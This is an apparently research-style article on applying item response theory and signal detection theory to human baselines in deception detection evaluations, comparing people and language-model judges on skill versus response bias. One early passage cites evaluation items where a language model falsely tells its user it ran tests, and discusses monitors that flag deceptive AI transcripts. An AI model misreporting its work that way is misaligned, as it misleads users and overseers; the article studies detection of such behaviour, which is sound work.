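# Item response theory for human baselines in deception detection evaluations

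## Human baselines and the basics of item response theory

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that psychologists and test makers use to separate a test taker's ability from the difficulty of the questions. In a deception detection evaluation, the test takers are judges, either people or AI systems, who decide which statements, messages or transcripts are deceptive. Evaluators usually compare an AI system's score with a human baseline, which is the score of a specified group of people on the same material. IRT could in principle keep that comparison meaningful when the people and the AI system took different tests.

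If a language model flags 70% of the deceptive transcripts in a test and a pilot group of people flags 65%, we can conclude very little from the comparison. The pilot group may have been the evaluator's own colleagues, who read such transcripts for a living, and the general public might do far worse. Because people tire, each person may have seen only twenty transcripts while the model saw a hundred, and those twenty may have been harder. Even on a hundred transcripts, the standard error of a 70% score is about 4.6 points, nearly as large as the gap. Response bias, a tendency to favor one answer, could also produce either score, since a judge who calls every transcript deceptive will flag all the deceptive ones.

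Published benchmarks are often vague about who produced their human scores. Fang, Oberski and Nguyen (2024), in *PATCH! Psychometrics-AssisTed benCHmarking of Large Language Models*, point out that the human score for MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of knowledge, comes from crowd workers, and a human score for MATH, a set of mathematics problems, from six university students. Such scores apply only to the people sampled. They also depend on the methods those people use, so a pilot group with a checklist and one without are two different baselines. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) describes people as poor lie detectors in general, but puts their accuracy at around 70% when they use structured methods, such as scoring a statement's content against fixed criteria.

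The choice of items can matter as much. *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos* (Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian, 2026) studied the related task of spotting deepfakes, which are videos fabricated or altered with AI. It compared 200 people with 95 AI detectors on two sets of videos. People did better on both, but their lead was wider on a new set of everyday scenes that the researchers filmed with mobile phones than on the standard benchmark.

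### Who judges whose deception

In the oldest kind of evaluation, people judge other people. *It's the deceiver, not the receiver* (Law, Jackson and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual design, in which senders lie or tell the truth in video or audio recordings and judges decide which, with guessing correct around 50% of the time. The answers can be averaged by judge, to give the percentage of senders each judge got right, or by sender, to give the percentage of judges who got that sender right.

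Researchers now give the same task to language models. MSUToday (2025), Michigan State University's news site, reports 12 experiments by David Markowitz and colleagues in which language models played more than 19,000 personas, called "AI participants", who judged truths and lies told by human subjects. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026) compares language models' judgements under six psychological theories of deception and reports accuracy on truths and lies separately.

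In the other main kind of evaluation, the sender is an AI model. An item might be a transcript in which a language model falsely tells its user that it ran tests, and the judge might be a person, a second language model or a detector that reads the first model's internal activity. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) discusses this kind of detector. All these evaluations test detection, which differs from resisting manipulation. A person can fail to recognise a fraudulent email and still not click on the link, and *Quantifying Phishing Susceptibility for Detection and Behavior Decisions* found that people performed differently when they evaluated messages than when they responded to them.

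### The response matrix and two models of it

The results of a deception detection evaluation fit into a response matrix, with a row for each judge and a column for each item. A cell holds 1 if the judge classified the item correctly, 0 if not, and stays empty if the judge never saw the item. The average of a row is the judge's accuracy. In *AI Measurement Science*, Truong and Koyejo (2025) call this scoring rather than measuring. They compare it with a mercury thermometer. People trust the height of the column as a measurement of temperature because they understand how heat expands mercury, but they have no such understanding of a row average. The average also discards the pattern of who got which item right. When the rows are sorted by total score and the columns by how many judges succeeded, a diagonal edge often appears between the 1s and 0s, with strong judges correct on almost every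 item and weak judges correct only on the easy ones.

The simplest statistical account of that pattern is the Rasch model, after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, who published it in 1960. Each judge has one number, ability, written θ (theta). Each item has one number, difficulty, written b. The chance of a correct judgement depends only on the difference between them:

P(correct) = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

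The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. A judge whose ability θ equals the item's difficulty b has a 50% chance of being correct. That chance rises to 73% if the judge's ability is one unit higher and to 88% if it is two units higher, and it falls to 27% if it is one unit lower. The difference θ − b is the natural logarithm of the odds of being correct, which is why psychometricians call the unit a logit.

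This equation is appealing for baselines because the difficulty b cancels out when two judges are compared on the same item. If their abilities are θ₁ and θ₂, the ratio of their odds of success is e^(θ₁ − θ₂). If the Rasch model holds, a comparison between a person and a language model therefore gives the same result, apart from sampling error, whichever items each of them saw.

The Rasch model treats every item as equally informative. The two-parameter model drops that restriction:

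P(correct) = σ(a(θ − b))

The new symbol a is the item's discrimination, a positive number that sets how sharply the chance of success rises with ability near the item's difficulty. With a = 2, a judge one unit above the difficulty succeeds 88% of the time and a judge one unit below it 12%. With a = 0.5 the figures are 62% and 38%, so a correct answer is only weak evidence of the judge's ability. In both models the chance of success approaches zero for very weak judges, although guessing on a balanced two-way choice yields 50%. A further parameter can set the minimum chance of success to that level.

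θ, a and b are not known in advance, so software searches for the values that make the observed response matrix most probable. Test makers use the word "calibration" for estimating the item parameters, a and b.

### Same score, different ability

Suppose two judges, Ana and Ben, each read ten transcripts and classify seven correctly. Ana's transcripts are easy, all with difficulty b = −1, and Ben's are hard, all with b = 1. Real item sets mix difficulties, but equal ones keep the arithmetic short. Under the Rasch model, the best estimate of a judge's ability θ is the value at which the expected number of correct answers equals the actual number. For both judges, σ(θ − b) = 0.7, so θ − b = ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Ana's estimated ability is therefore −1 + 0.85 = −0.15, and Ben's is 1 + 0.85 = 1.85.

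Ana and Ben both scored 70%, but their estimated abilities are two logits apart. Ben would be expected to judge nine or more of Ana's ten transcripts correctly, and Ana between two and three of Ben's. Ana's expected score is below chance, so a model of two-way judgements needs a chance floor before its predictions can be taken literally. Ten answers also give an imprecise estimate of ability. The standard error of each estimate is about 0.69 logits, so the two-logit gap is only about twice its own standard error.

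Ana and Ben get different ability estimates only because they read different transcripts. If they had read the same ten, the Rasch model would have given them the same estimate, whichever seven each got right. Under the model, the probability of a judge's full set of answers is a product with one factor per item. In the expanded product, the answers and the judge's ability θ appear together only in the term e^(θS), where S is the number correct, so once S is known, which items the judge got right gives no further information about θ.

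In the two-parameter model, the pattern of correct answers matters because each correct answer is weighted by the item's discrimination. The two additional judges below each get two of four items right, and all four items have b = 0.

| Judge | Item 1 (a = 0.5) | Item 2 (a = 0.5) | Item 3 (a = 2) | Item 4 (a = 2) | Raw score | Estimated θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 of 4 | 0.86 |
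| Dan | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 of 4 | −0.86 |

Carla succeeded on the items that separate strong judges from weak ones. Dan succeeded on items that nearly anyone might get right or wrong.

The same arithmetic applies to the language model at 70% and the pilot group at 65%. If we treat the group as a single judge and all the items as equally hard, the two scores are 0.23 logits apart. So if the group's transcripts were in fact a quarter of a logit harder than the language model's, the group would have the higher ability despite its lower score.

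### What has to be true for this to work

A single θ can describe a judge only if all the items test the same skill, and even a narrow task may not meet this condition. Lalor, Wu and Yu (2016), in *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory*, asked about 1,000 people on each of two sets of 90 sentence pairs whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. The answers formed three scales, one for each correct label, which suggests that recognising a contradiction and recognising an implication are separate abilities. Deception items carry two labels, honest and deceptive, and could split in the same way. Maertens, Götz and colleagues (2023), in *The Misinformation Susceptibility Test (MIST)*, arrived at a similar split for news headlines, with one ability to recognise real headlines and another to recognise fake ones, under a general ability to tell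 them apart.

The responses must also be independent once ability is given, so that success on one item doesn't help predict success on the next. Suppose ten transcripts come from one sender with a telltale habit. A judge who notices the habit gets all ten right, while a judge who misses it may get none, so the ten items hold little more information than one. The fitted model would then overstate its precision. Test makers look for correlations between pairs of items that ability doesn't explain, and remove the items responsible. Lalor and colleagues kept 124 of their 180 sentence pairs after checks of this kind. They dropped one whole category, the implication pairs on which earlier annotators had disagreed, because no interpretable model fitted it. Removing so many items gives a cleaner test, but it may also remove the ambiguous cases that an evaluator of deception cares about.

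Item parameters must also hold across groups. *The test of basic Mechanics Conceptual Understanding (bMCU)* states that the items must measure the same thing in girls and boys. This requirement is easily violated. In the study by Lalor and colleagues, one sentence pair described soccer players in one sentence and football players in the other. Its official label was "contradiction", which is right for an American reader but wrong for much of the world, and they removed the pair by hand. Groups can also differ in how readily they give one of the answers. *Face Identification Proficiency Test Designed Using Item Response Theory* (2021) explains that many items asking whether two photographs show the same face would look harder for forensic examiners than for students, even though the examiners are more able, because the two groups use the response scale differently.

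Psychometricians use differential item functioning (DIF) analysis to find items on which two groups of equal ability succeed at different rates. *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* applies this analysis to people and chatbots. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, give a reason to expect such differences. They argue that phrasing, sampling settings and surrounding context shift an AI model's performance systematically, whereas psychometric theories allow for random errors.

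All of this assumes that judges differ in ability, which decades of research on human lie detection give reason to doubt.

### A scale without a natural zero

Adding 5 to every judge's ability θ and every item's difficulty b leaves each difference θ − b, and therefore every predicted probability, unchanged. The response matrix therefore does not determine the zero point of the scale, and the analyst has to choose it. In the two-parameter model the unit is also arbitrary, because doubling all abilities and difficulties and halving all discriminations leaves the predictions unchanged.

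Truong and Koyejo mention one convention for the Rasch model, which is to make the item difficulties sum to zero. Lalor and colleagues use another, which gives the calibrating sample an average ability of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An ability of 1.2 then means 1.2 standard deviations above the average of the people who supplied the data. Those people were US-based workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site with approval ratings above 97%. If they had been linguists, the same system would have received a lower ability score for the same answers.

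An analyst can also set the scale's zero point by fixing some or all item parameters at values from an earlier calibration. Fang and colleagues did this with TIMSS 2011, an international mathematics test for school pupils. They gave its 88 released items to GPT-4V and Gemini-Pro-Vision, two AI models that can read images, and estimated the models' abilities using item parameters from pupils in 56 countries and regions, typically about 4,000 in each. The models can then be compared with deliberately sampled populations, which a convenience sample of six students would not allow.

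*Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) similarly placed personas played by language models on human-calibrated scales of digital skills. The personas averaged 2.4 units above people on computer skills and 0.85 units above them on mobile-device skills. These gaps are hard to interpret without knowing how much people vary. The human standard deviations were 3.97 and 2.88, so the personas led by about 0.6 and 0.3 of a standard deviation.

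### Average accuracy as a rival definition of capability

Most AI evaluations report only average accuracy. Jo and Wilson argue that this practice implicitly relies on a theory of capability that psychologists call classical test theory, in which an observed score is a true score plus random error and capability is average performance over the questions. IRT instead defines capability as a latent trait that gives rise to the answers. The two definitions can lead to different conclusions from the same data. In a test of seven open language models, Jo and Wilson found that one model had equal accuracy on two tasks but a lower estimated ability on the task with the easier questions. The model rankings were mostly the same under both methods.

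Accuracy and estimated ability differ more when the reference is human. Lalor and colleagues tested a neural network on their sentence pairs. On the easier implication pairs, its accuracy was 96.5% but its ability was −0.13, slightly below the average crowd worker, because nearly everyone gets those pairs right. On the harder contradiction pairs, its accuracy fell to 78.9%, yet its ability was 1.78, above roughly 96% of the crowd. The two ability scales were fitted separately and measure different skills, so each score shows the network's standing among people on that skill, and one cannot be subtracted from the other. The comparison is cleaner within contradictions, where accuracy dropped nine points from the easier set to the harder one (87.9% to 78.9%) while estimated ability hardly changed (1.54 and 1.78).

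The choice of scoring method can also change how certain a human–AI comparison looks. When Fang and colleagues ranked GPT-4V by percentage correct, its confidence interval did not overlap with that of South Korea, the next best. With IRT, the two intervals overlapped. Hungary also fell from 11th place to 16th.

The case for average accuracy is still stronger in one common situation, when every judge sees the same items and those items are a fair sample of what the judge will meet in use. Someone who wants to know what share of deceptive transcripts a monitor will catch next month needs a percentage, and an ability of 0.4 logits can't be converted to one without further assumptions. When the items are identical, the Rasch model ranks the judges in the same order as accuracy does. Accuracy also doesn't require the extra data needed to calibrate items for IRT. The case for latent ability rests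 on situations where accuracy scores aren't comparable, because judges saw different items or because one test is harder than another. Jo and Wilson decline to call either theory better and ask evaluators to state which one they are using.

### IRT in AI evaluation

IRT was long used in educational tests such as the GRE and TOEFL before Lalor and colleagues applied it to natural language processing in 2016. A year later, José Hernández-Orallo argued for measuring the abilities of AI systems instead of their scores on particular tasks. Researchers have since used IRT mainly to shrink large benchmarks to a small fraction of their items, and the Epoch Capabilities Index uses a related method to combine about 40 benchmarks into one scale, according to a blog post about the paper *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. The paper, by Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), fits the two-parameter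 model to eight safety benchmarks, but it tests only language models and has no human baseline.

As of December 2026, no published study appears to fit IRT to a human baseline for AI deception. The closest work is the news test by Maertens and colleagues. They used GPT-2, an early language model, to write thousands of fake headlines, took real ones from reputable outlets, and had experts review the pool. They then gave the headlines that passed to 409 people and used IRT, among other criteria, to choose 20 items, half real and half fake. A further 7,674 people in the United Kingdom and the United States supplied national norms, so anyone's score can be compared with a defined population. The task differs from detecting AI deception because participants judge whether a headline is real news, with no conversation to read and no sender whose honesty is in question.

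## Telling skill at detection from readiness to suspect

IRT usually starts from a response matrix that records only whether each judgement was correct. This loses little information on an arithmetic test but a lot in deception detection. A judge who calls every transcript honest gets all the honest ones right and all the deceptive ones wrong, so the 1s in that judge's row come from trust alone. To separate skill from trust, an evaluator has to keep the judge's answer, "deceptive" or "honest", beside the item's true label.

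### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory is the standard tool for separating a judge's skill at detection from their readiness to suspect. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* describes it as the primary model for sensory experiments, in which an observer reports whether a faint sight or sound was present. The theory starts from two rates. The hit rate, H, is the share of deceptive items the judge calls deceptive. The false alarm rate, F, is the share of honest items the judge calls deceptive, so accuracy on honest items is 1 − F.

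Suppose that every item gives the judge an impression of dishonesty, which we can picture as a point on a line. The impressions from honest items form a bell curve. Those from deceptive items form a second curve with the same spread, a little further along, and the two overlap. The judge sets a cut-off and calls everything beyond it deceptive. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the centres. Both can be calculated from the two rates:

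d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into the matching point on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A judge who only guesses has H = F and therefore a d′ of zero, however strongly that judge favors one answer. A positive c means that the judge needs a strong impression before calling anything deceptive, which is truth bias. A negative c is lie bias. Wright, Berry and Bird (2013), in *Deceptively simple*, recommend these two measures for lie detection, because percentage correct mixes skill with truth bias whenever a test holds unequal numbers of lies and truths. (One sentence of their review gives the signs of c the wrong way round, but their formula and their data follow the convention used here.)

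### Truth bias in people

The largest body of evidence on human judges is *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006), a meta-analysis of 206 documents covering 24,483 judges. In a typical study, 41 people each judged 16 messages from 16 strangers. The messages lasted just under a minute, and the judges had no training or equipment. Overall accuracy was about 54%. In the 207 samples of judges for which lies and truths could be scored separately, people correctly classified 47.55% of the lies and 61.34% of the truths. The average d′ was 0.24.

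Truth-default theory, developed by the communication researcher Timothy Levine, attributes the gap between lies and truths to people believing what they hear unless something prompts them to doubt it. They are usually right to do so, because most communication is honest. Bond and DePaulo instead suggest that people hesitate to call a statement a lie because it implies that the speaker is a liar, which is a serious accusation. If that is the main reason, people might be quicker to accuse a chatbot than a person, and truth bias measured on human senders would be a poor guide to a baseline for AI deception.

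Truth bias isn't a fixed human trait. Wright, Berry and Bird (2012), in *You can't kid a kidder*, had 51 adults play a competitive game in small groups. On each turn, one player followed a card's instruction to give a true or a false opinion for about 20 seconds, and the others judged which it was. The most credible speaker and the most accurate judge each won £50. Under these conditions, people judged 46.7% of the statements truthful, a slight lie bias (average c = −0.086), but their average d′ was 0.242, almost the same as in the meta-analysis.

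The same pattern appears across the studies that Bond and DePaulo pooled. Samples that did better on lies tended to do worse on truths (r = −0.53), as we would expect if the studies differed mainly in how suspicious their judges were. Judges also believed senders less often when the senders had a special motive to succeed (53.4% of messages against 57.2%), though accuracy was nearly the same in both groups of studies. Experiments that varied the motive directly did find a small gain in discrimination, so motive may affect both discrimination and suspicion. A human baseline reported only as a hit rate would change with the instructions and the stakes, even if the judges' skill stayed the same.

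### AI judges with the opposite bias

The 12 experiments mentioned earlier, with over 19,000 AI judges, show how strong response bias can be. In *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, Markowitz and Levine (2025) had one model, Google's gemini-1.5-flash, judge recordings of people. They varied the kind and length of the communication, the medium (audio alone or with video), the proportion of lies and the persona the model played. According to Higley (2025), in *Can AI tell when someone's lying?*, the AI judges in one experiment correctly judged 85.8% of the lies and 19.5% of the truths.

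Those figures look nothing like the human ones. The table works both through the formulas.

| | People (Bond and DePaulo) | AI judges (one experiment by Markowitz and Levine) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on lies (H) | 47.55% | 85.8% |
| Accuracy on truths (1 − F) | 61.34% | 19.5% |
| False alarm rate (F) | 38.66% | 80.5% |
| z(H) | −0.06 | 1.07 |
| z(F) | −0.29 | 0.86 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 0.23 | 0.21 |
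| Criterion, c | 0.17 | −0.97 |

The rounded human figures in the abstract, 47% and 61%, give a d′ of 0.20 and a c of 0.18. People and the AI judges have nearly equal sensitivity but opposite biases. The AI judges would therefore look far better than people if only the lies were scored, and far worse if only the truths were.

This comparison illustrates the method and is not a finding about people and models. The human figures average over hundreds of sets of messages, while the AI figures come from one experiment with its own recordings, which may have been easier or harder to judge. The comparison also assumes that the two bell curves have the same spread. Suppose that deceptive items varied a quarter more than honest ones in how dishonest they seemed. If a judge with the human hit and false alarm rates loosened the cut-off until F reached 80.5%, d′ would fall to about zero even though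 the judge's skill had not changed. When two judges have very different cut-offs, an evaluator should collect confidence ratings, which show how hits and false alarms change together as the cut-off moves.

The AI judges' bias depended heavily on the material. When they assessed what people said about their feelings towards friends, they reached their best accuracy, 57.7%, and called 71.7% of the statements true. If half of those statements were lies, the two figures imply 36% accuracy on lies and 79% on truths, which gives a d′ of 0.46 and a c of 0.59. In interrogations about cheating, the same model judged more than three-quarters of the interviewees to be cheaters who were lying. On a set of interviews where people score above 70%, its accuracy fell to 15.9% when the mix of liars and truth-tellers was realistic. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, a follow-up by the same two researchers,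 reports that the "FBI agent" and "undergraduate" personas did not differ meaningfully in accuracy or bias.

The follow-up shows that the prompt can matter as much as the material. Four language models made 39,200 judgements of written statements, each under instructions based on one theory of deception. Accuracy ranged only from 50.9% to 58.8% across the theories, but the share of statements called truthful ranged from 32.2% to 88.1%. Markowitz and Levine conclude that a theory gave the models a decision rule but no better information about the message. c therefore describes a model together with its prompt, and a report of it is incomplete unless it specifies both.

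Models also differ from each other in how readily they suspect a lie. *Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2025) found less truth bias in reasoning models than in other language models, though still more than in people. Several advanced models of that time, including OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek's R1, were good at recognizing truths and poor at detecting lies, while the AI judges in the table showed the reverse pattern.

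Some results are too poor for bias to explain. In the follow-up, models guided by one of the theories were right about only 29% to 32% of the interviews in which students denied cheating, in a dataset meant to be half lies. Bias alone cannot push accuracy below 50% on a balanced set, because a judge who favors one label gains on that label what it loses on the other. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) makes this point about a related task, judging whether a person or an AI wrote a text. A change of criterion affects all texts alike, so sensitivity below zero means the judge's evidence points to the wrong answer. In the cheating interviews, the honest students must have looked more deceptive to the models than the cheaters did.

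### Is percentage correct good enough?

Bond and DePaulo provide the best argument for not separating skill at detection from readiness to suspect. Across their 207 samples, percentage correct and d′ correlated at 0.988, and they write that this should hearten researchers who had been using percentages.

The correlation holds because nearly nine in ten samples in the meta-analysis judged equal numbers of lies and truths, and the judges' bias was mild. On a balanced set, a judge with a d′ of 1 scores 69.1% correct with a neutral criterion, 68.9% with the average human criterion of 0.17, and 62.4% with the AI judges' criterion of −0.97. So percentage correct works well for comparing groups of people on balanced sets, but fails when a judge is as biased as the AI judges were.

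### What a correctness-only model does with a biased judge

IRT can make this error larger, even though it adjusts for the difficulty of the items each judge saw. Suppose an evaluator has 100 transcripts, half of them deceptive, and gives each judge a random 20 to keep the task short. About one judge in five will get at least 13 deceptive transcripts or at least 13 honest ones.

A judge with the AI accuracies from the table should get about 12.5 right on 13 deceptive and 7 honest transcripts, compared with 10.5 for the average person. On 7 deceptive and 13 honest transcripts, the judge should get about 8.5 right, compared with 11.3 for the person. The judge does better than the average person on the first set and much worse on the second, although its skill is the same on both.

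Calibrating the Rasch model on people widens the gap. People judge lies correctly less often than truths, so the model treats deceptive transcripts as harder. If all items with the same label are equally hard and the average person has an ability of 0, the difficulties are 0.10 for deceptive transcripts and −0.46 for honest ones. The biased judge's estimated ability is then 0.43 on the first draw and −0.57 on the second, a difference of 1.00 logit. If the model treated all transcripts as equally hard, the difference would be 0.81. The gap widens because the calibrated model gives the judge extra credit for harder items that it got right by suspecting everyone.

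The two-parameter model can fail in a worse way, because it can fit the data perfectly while measuring suspicion instead of skill. If all judges are equally sensitive and differ only in how suspicious they are, the more suspicious ones will be correct more often on deceptive items and less often on honest items. The model can reproduce this pattern exactly by using θ to represent suspicion and giving items with one label positive discrimination and items with the other negative discrimination. Test makers normally drop items with negative discrimination as faulty. Here that would remove every item with one of the two labels, and the remaining items would look like a clean, reliable test of ability.

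This is a realistic danger for deception detection, since people vary little in their ability to detect lies. Response bias alone could also produce part of the split described earlier, in which a test of news headlines was found to measure one ability to recognise real headlines and another to recognise fake ones.

### Modelling the answer instead of its correctness

The remedy is to model whether the judge said "deceptive" and to let the item's label enter as a predictor:

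log-odds(judge i calls item j deceptive) = βᵢ + δᵢxⱼ + sⱼ

The first term, βᵢ, is the judge's bias, defined as the log-odds of answering "deceptive" to an item of ordinary appearance, halfway between the two labels. A positive βᵢ means lie bias, so βᵢ and c have opposite signs.

The label, xⱼ, is +½ for a deceptive item and −½ for an honest one. Its multiplier, δᵢ, is the judge's sensitivity, which is how much the log-odds of answering "deceptive" rise when the item is deceptive rather than honest. A judge who can't tell lies from truths has a δ of zero. The labels are coded as ±½ because if honest items were coded 0 and deceptive ones 1, β would describe only the judge's false alarms, and a skilled judge would look more trusting than an unskilled one with the same criterion. *Signal Detection Theory vs. Logistic Regression* (Ben-Shachar, 2019) makes the same point about coding and shows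 by simulation that regressing answers on labels recovers the signal detection measures. If the formula uses the normal curve instead of the logistic one, δ equals d′ and β equals −c.

The last term, sⱼ, measures how suspicious item j looks, regardless of its label. Items with a nervous but truthful witness or a clumsy liar have a high sⱼ, while items with a smooth liar have a low one. A high sⱼ makes a deceptive item easy and an honest item hard, which a single difficulty parameter does not show.

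In these units, the average person from the meta-analysis has β = −0.28 and δ = 0.36, and the AI judges have β = 1.61 and δ = 0.38. The AI judges are slightly ahead on sensitivity here but slightly behind on d′, so the order depends on the choice of curve and isn't meaningful. When an honest sender looks nervous, with s = 1, the average person's log-odds of a false accusation are −0.28 − 0.18 + 1 = 0.54. That is a 63% chance, compared with 39% for an honest sender of ordinary appearance. For the AI judges, the chance rises from 80.5% to 92%.

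As in the Rasch model, the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. Here the analyst must also decide how much of the difference between lies and truths to attribute to the items. Making all the deceptive items look more suspicious and all the honest ones less so changes no prediction if every δ falls to compensate. Analysts usually resolve this by setting the average of s to zero within each label. The average transparency of the lies then becomes part of δ, so a judge's sensitivity is specific to the set of items, and every judge's δ is higher if the set contains many clumsy liars.

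Splitting one score into two also reduces precision. For a judge without much bias who reads ten deceptive and ten honest transcripts, the standard error of δ is about 0.9, more than twice the typical human δ of 0.36. Sensitivity is even harder to measure in a strongly biased judge, because each answer provides little information when nearly all of them are "deceptive". The AI judges' response rates would give a standard error of about 1.2 on the same twenty items. One short session therefore provides almost no information about a person's sensitivity, although many sessions together can give a precise estimate of a group's average.

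Bias and sensitivity can be correlated even though they have separate terms in the formula. The thesis *Generalized linear mixed modeling of signal detection theory* found such a correlation in a set of memory data, especially across items. An analyst should estimate the correlation rather than assume it is zero.

### Where this model comes from

Researchers developed models of this kind mainly for memory and for exams. In a memory experiment, a participant sees a word or picture and says whether it appeared earlier, a choice with the same structure as calling a transcript deceptive or honest. *Signal Detection Models with Random Participant and Item Effects* (Rouder, Lu and Sun, 2007) lets both participants and items vary. Lawrence DeCarlo had linked signal detection to logistic regression in 1998. His later paper, *On Some Applications of Signal Detection Theory in Psychology and Education*,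 describes a version with item effects for trainee radiologists looking for fractures in ankle X-rays. The X-ray study closely parallels deception detection because the trainee must choose between two answers, the researcher knows the truth, and some healthy ankles look broken. *Fused SDT/IRT Models for Mixed-Format Exams* (DeCarlo, 2024) joins a signal detection model for multiple-choice questions to an IRT model for open-ended ones.

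Researchers disagree somewhat about how badly ordinary IRT does without these additions. *Estimating measures of latent variables from m-alternative forced choice responses* (2019) calls IRT invalid for tasks in which people pick the correct option from several, but also finds that the Rasch model is a special case of signal detection theory and often a good approximation.

The most direct test comes from memory research. *Bayesian modeling of item heterogeneity in dichotomous recognition memory data* (Güsten, Berron and colleagues, 2022) combines the Rasch model with a person-level bias parameter. In simulations, the combined model's ability estimates correlated at 0.885 with the true values, against 0.857 for a plain Rasch model. On tests that were too hard for the average participant, the correlations were 0.852 and 0.794. With real answers from an online memory test, cross-validation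 gave almost all the weight to the combined model. These are modest gains in ranking people who resemble each other, and they don't show how large the error becomes when one judge is a language model that classifies four out of five honest people as lying.

### When bias is rational

A judge may have good reason to be biased. If lies are rare, a doubtful statement is probably true. If a false accusation does more harm than a missed lie, a careful judge should accuse less often. Nils Köbis, a behavioral scientist quoted in Neuroscience News' *AI Increases Lie Accusations, Changing How We Trust and Detect Deception*, says that openly accusing someone of lying takes a lot of courage and evidence.

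Signal detection theory lets us calculate how much bias is justified. If p is the share of items that are deceptive, the criterion with the lowest expected cost is

c* = (1/d′) × ln[ ((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss) ]

Because the formula divides by d′, small changes in p shift the best criterion a lot when sensitivity is low and each item gives only weak evidence. With equal costs, the average human criterion of 0.17 would be best if 49% of statements were lies, and the AI judges' much lower criterion of −0.97 would be best if 55% were. At a more realistic 10%, the best criterion for someone with average human sensitivity is near 10, which in practice means never accusing anyone. By this standard, people are if anything too suspicious when lies are that rare.

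The objection therefore shows that c should not be treated as a measure of incompetence. Percentage correct is still flawed, because it mixes skill at detection with readiness to suspect. The objection also reveals a weakness in how evaluators collect baselines. Judges who aren't told what share of the statements are lies have to assume one. People may base their assumption on everyday life, while a language model's depends on its training and prompt, so a difference in c may reflect only these different assumptions.

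Evaluators can reduce this problem by telling every judge the base rate and the penalty for each kind of error, then checking whether the judges' answers change as they should. Laubrock did this with base rates in the authorship task. When the stated share of AI-written texts changes, an ideal observer's log-odds should move by as much as the prior log-odds, so going from 50% to 10% should lower them by 2.2. Language models fresh from pretraining moved by less than they should, and most of the versions further trained as assistants moved by more. Stating a base rate therefore won't by itself make all judges comparable.

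How much the remaining bias matters depends on how the judge will be used. If a monitor outputs a graded suspicion score, its operator can move the cut-off after the evaluation, and sensitivity limits what any cut-off can achieve. If it outputs only a verdict, the operator cannot adjust its bias, and a monitor with the hit and false alarm rates in the table would flag about 80 of every 100 honest senders as deceptive.

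## How much people differ in detecting lies

IRT ranks judges by finding differences between them that chance can't explain. If everyone in a pilot group is equally skilled, the top scorer is only the luckiest, and no statistical model can rank them meaningfully. The evidence suggests that people are very nearly equal in skill when they judge short statements from strangers and have nothing to check the statements against.

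### How much of the spread is luck

If every judge had a 50% chance of being right about each of 16 messages, the number in a typical experiment, their scores would still have a standard deviation of 12.5 percentage points, and about one judge in ten would get 11 or more right. To measure how much skill varies, a researcher first has to subtract this chance variation.

Bond and DePaulo made this correction in a second meta-analysis, published in 2008, which pooled 247 samples. Law and colleagues report that it covered 12,704 judges and 6,060 senders. After the correction, the share of lies that judges detected had a standard deviation of less than one percentage point. If the average person catches 48% of lies, about two-thirds of people would have a true rate between 47% and 49%.

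The same research can be expressed in terms of reliability, the share of the variation in test scores that comes from real differences between the people tested. A reliability of 0 means the variation is all luck, and researchers usually want at least 0.70. According to Law and colleagues, Bond and DePaulo's estimates were 0.13 for accuracy and 0.43 for credulity, the share of messages that a judge believes. A short test therefore measures credulity, a form of response bias, more reliably than it measures skill.

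If skill varied much, people who were good at spotting lies should also have been good at recognizing truths, but the correlation between the two was −0.09. This is weaker evidence that skill varies little than it looks, because differences in suspicion lower the correlation even when skill varies.

### Judging liars in a foreign language

Law and colleagues wondered whether the words made lies harder to detect. People with aphasia, a language impairment, had detected lies better than people with normal language, who performed at chance. If words mislead most judges, removing them might show who is good at reading voices and faces.

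In their first study, English-speaking psychology students in Sydney judged 12 recordings of people speaking German, seven of them lies. The recordings were audio only, silent video or video with sound. The 123 students whose answers the researchers analyzed were right 45.4% of the time, slightly worse than chance, and the reliability of their accuracy was 0.15. The students also took tests of intelligence, hearing, emotion perception and personality. None of these predicted accuracy after the researchers corrected for the number of correlations they had checked.

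In the second study, 117 native German speakers in Ulm and Berlin judged 18 recordings. They were right 55.7% of the time, but reliability was only 0.03.

In both studies, scores varied about as much as they would if all the judges were equally skilled. Given how many people got each recording right, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 13.6 points in the first study and 10.4 in the second. The actual standard deviations were 14.7 and 10.6. With so few judges, these differences are too small to be clear evidence that skill varied.

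The recordings differed much more than the judges did. In the German sample, 18% of judges were right about the hardest recording and 90% about the easiest, and the reliability of the differences between recordings was 0.97. The comparison with the judges' 0.03 is uneven, because each recording had 117 judges while each judge had only 18 recordings. With 18 judges per recording, the reliability would still have been about 0.83.

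The reliability of credulity scores was below zero in the first study, no better than that of accuracy scores, and only 0.29 in the second. Short tests can fail to measure response bias, just as they can fail to measure accuracy.

### Forty-five thousand judgements

Law and colleagues concluded that the outcome depends mostly on the sender. But they counted each recording as a separate sender, even though the recordings came from only ten people, so they could not tell whether a lie was easy to detect because of the person or because of the particular message. Volz, Reinhard and Müller (2023), in *Is It the Judge, the Sender, or Just the Individual Message?*, separated the two by using several messages from each sender and estimating sender and message effects at the same time.

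*Are some people better liars, or are some lies more convincing?* (Young, 2023) describes a dataset of more than 45,000 judgements about whether someone was lying. Eighty students and staff at Miami University each made four videos, speaking truthfully and falsely about people they liked and disliked. Almost 3,000 participants then watched 16 statements each and said whether each was a lie and how confident they were.

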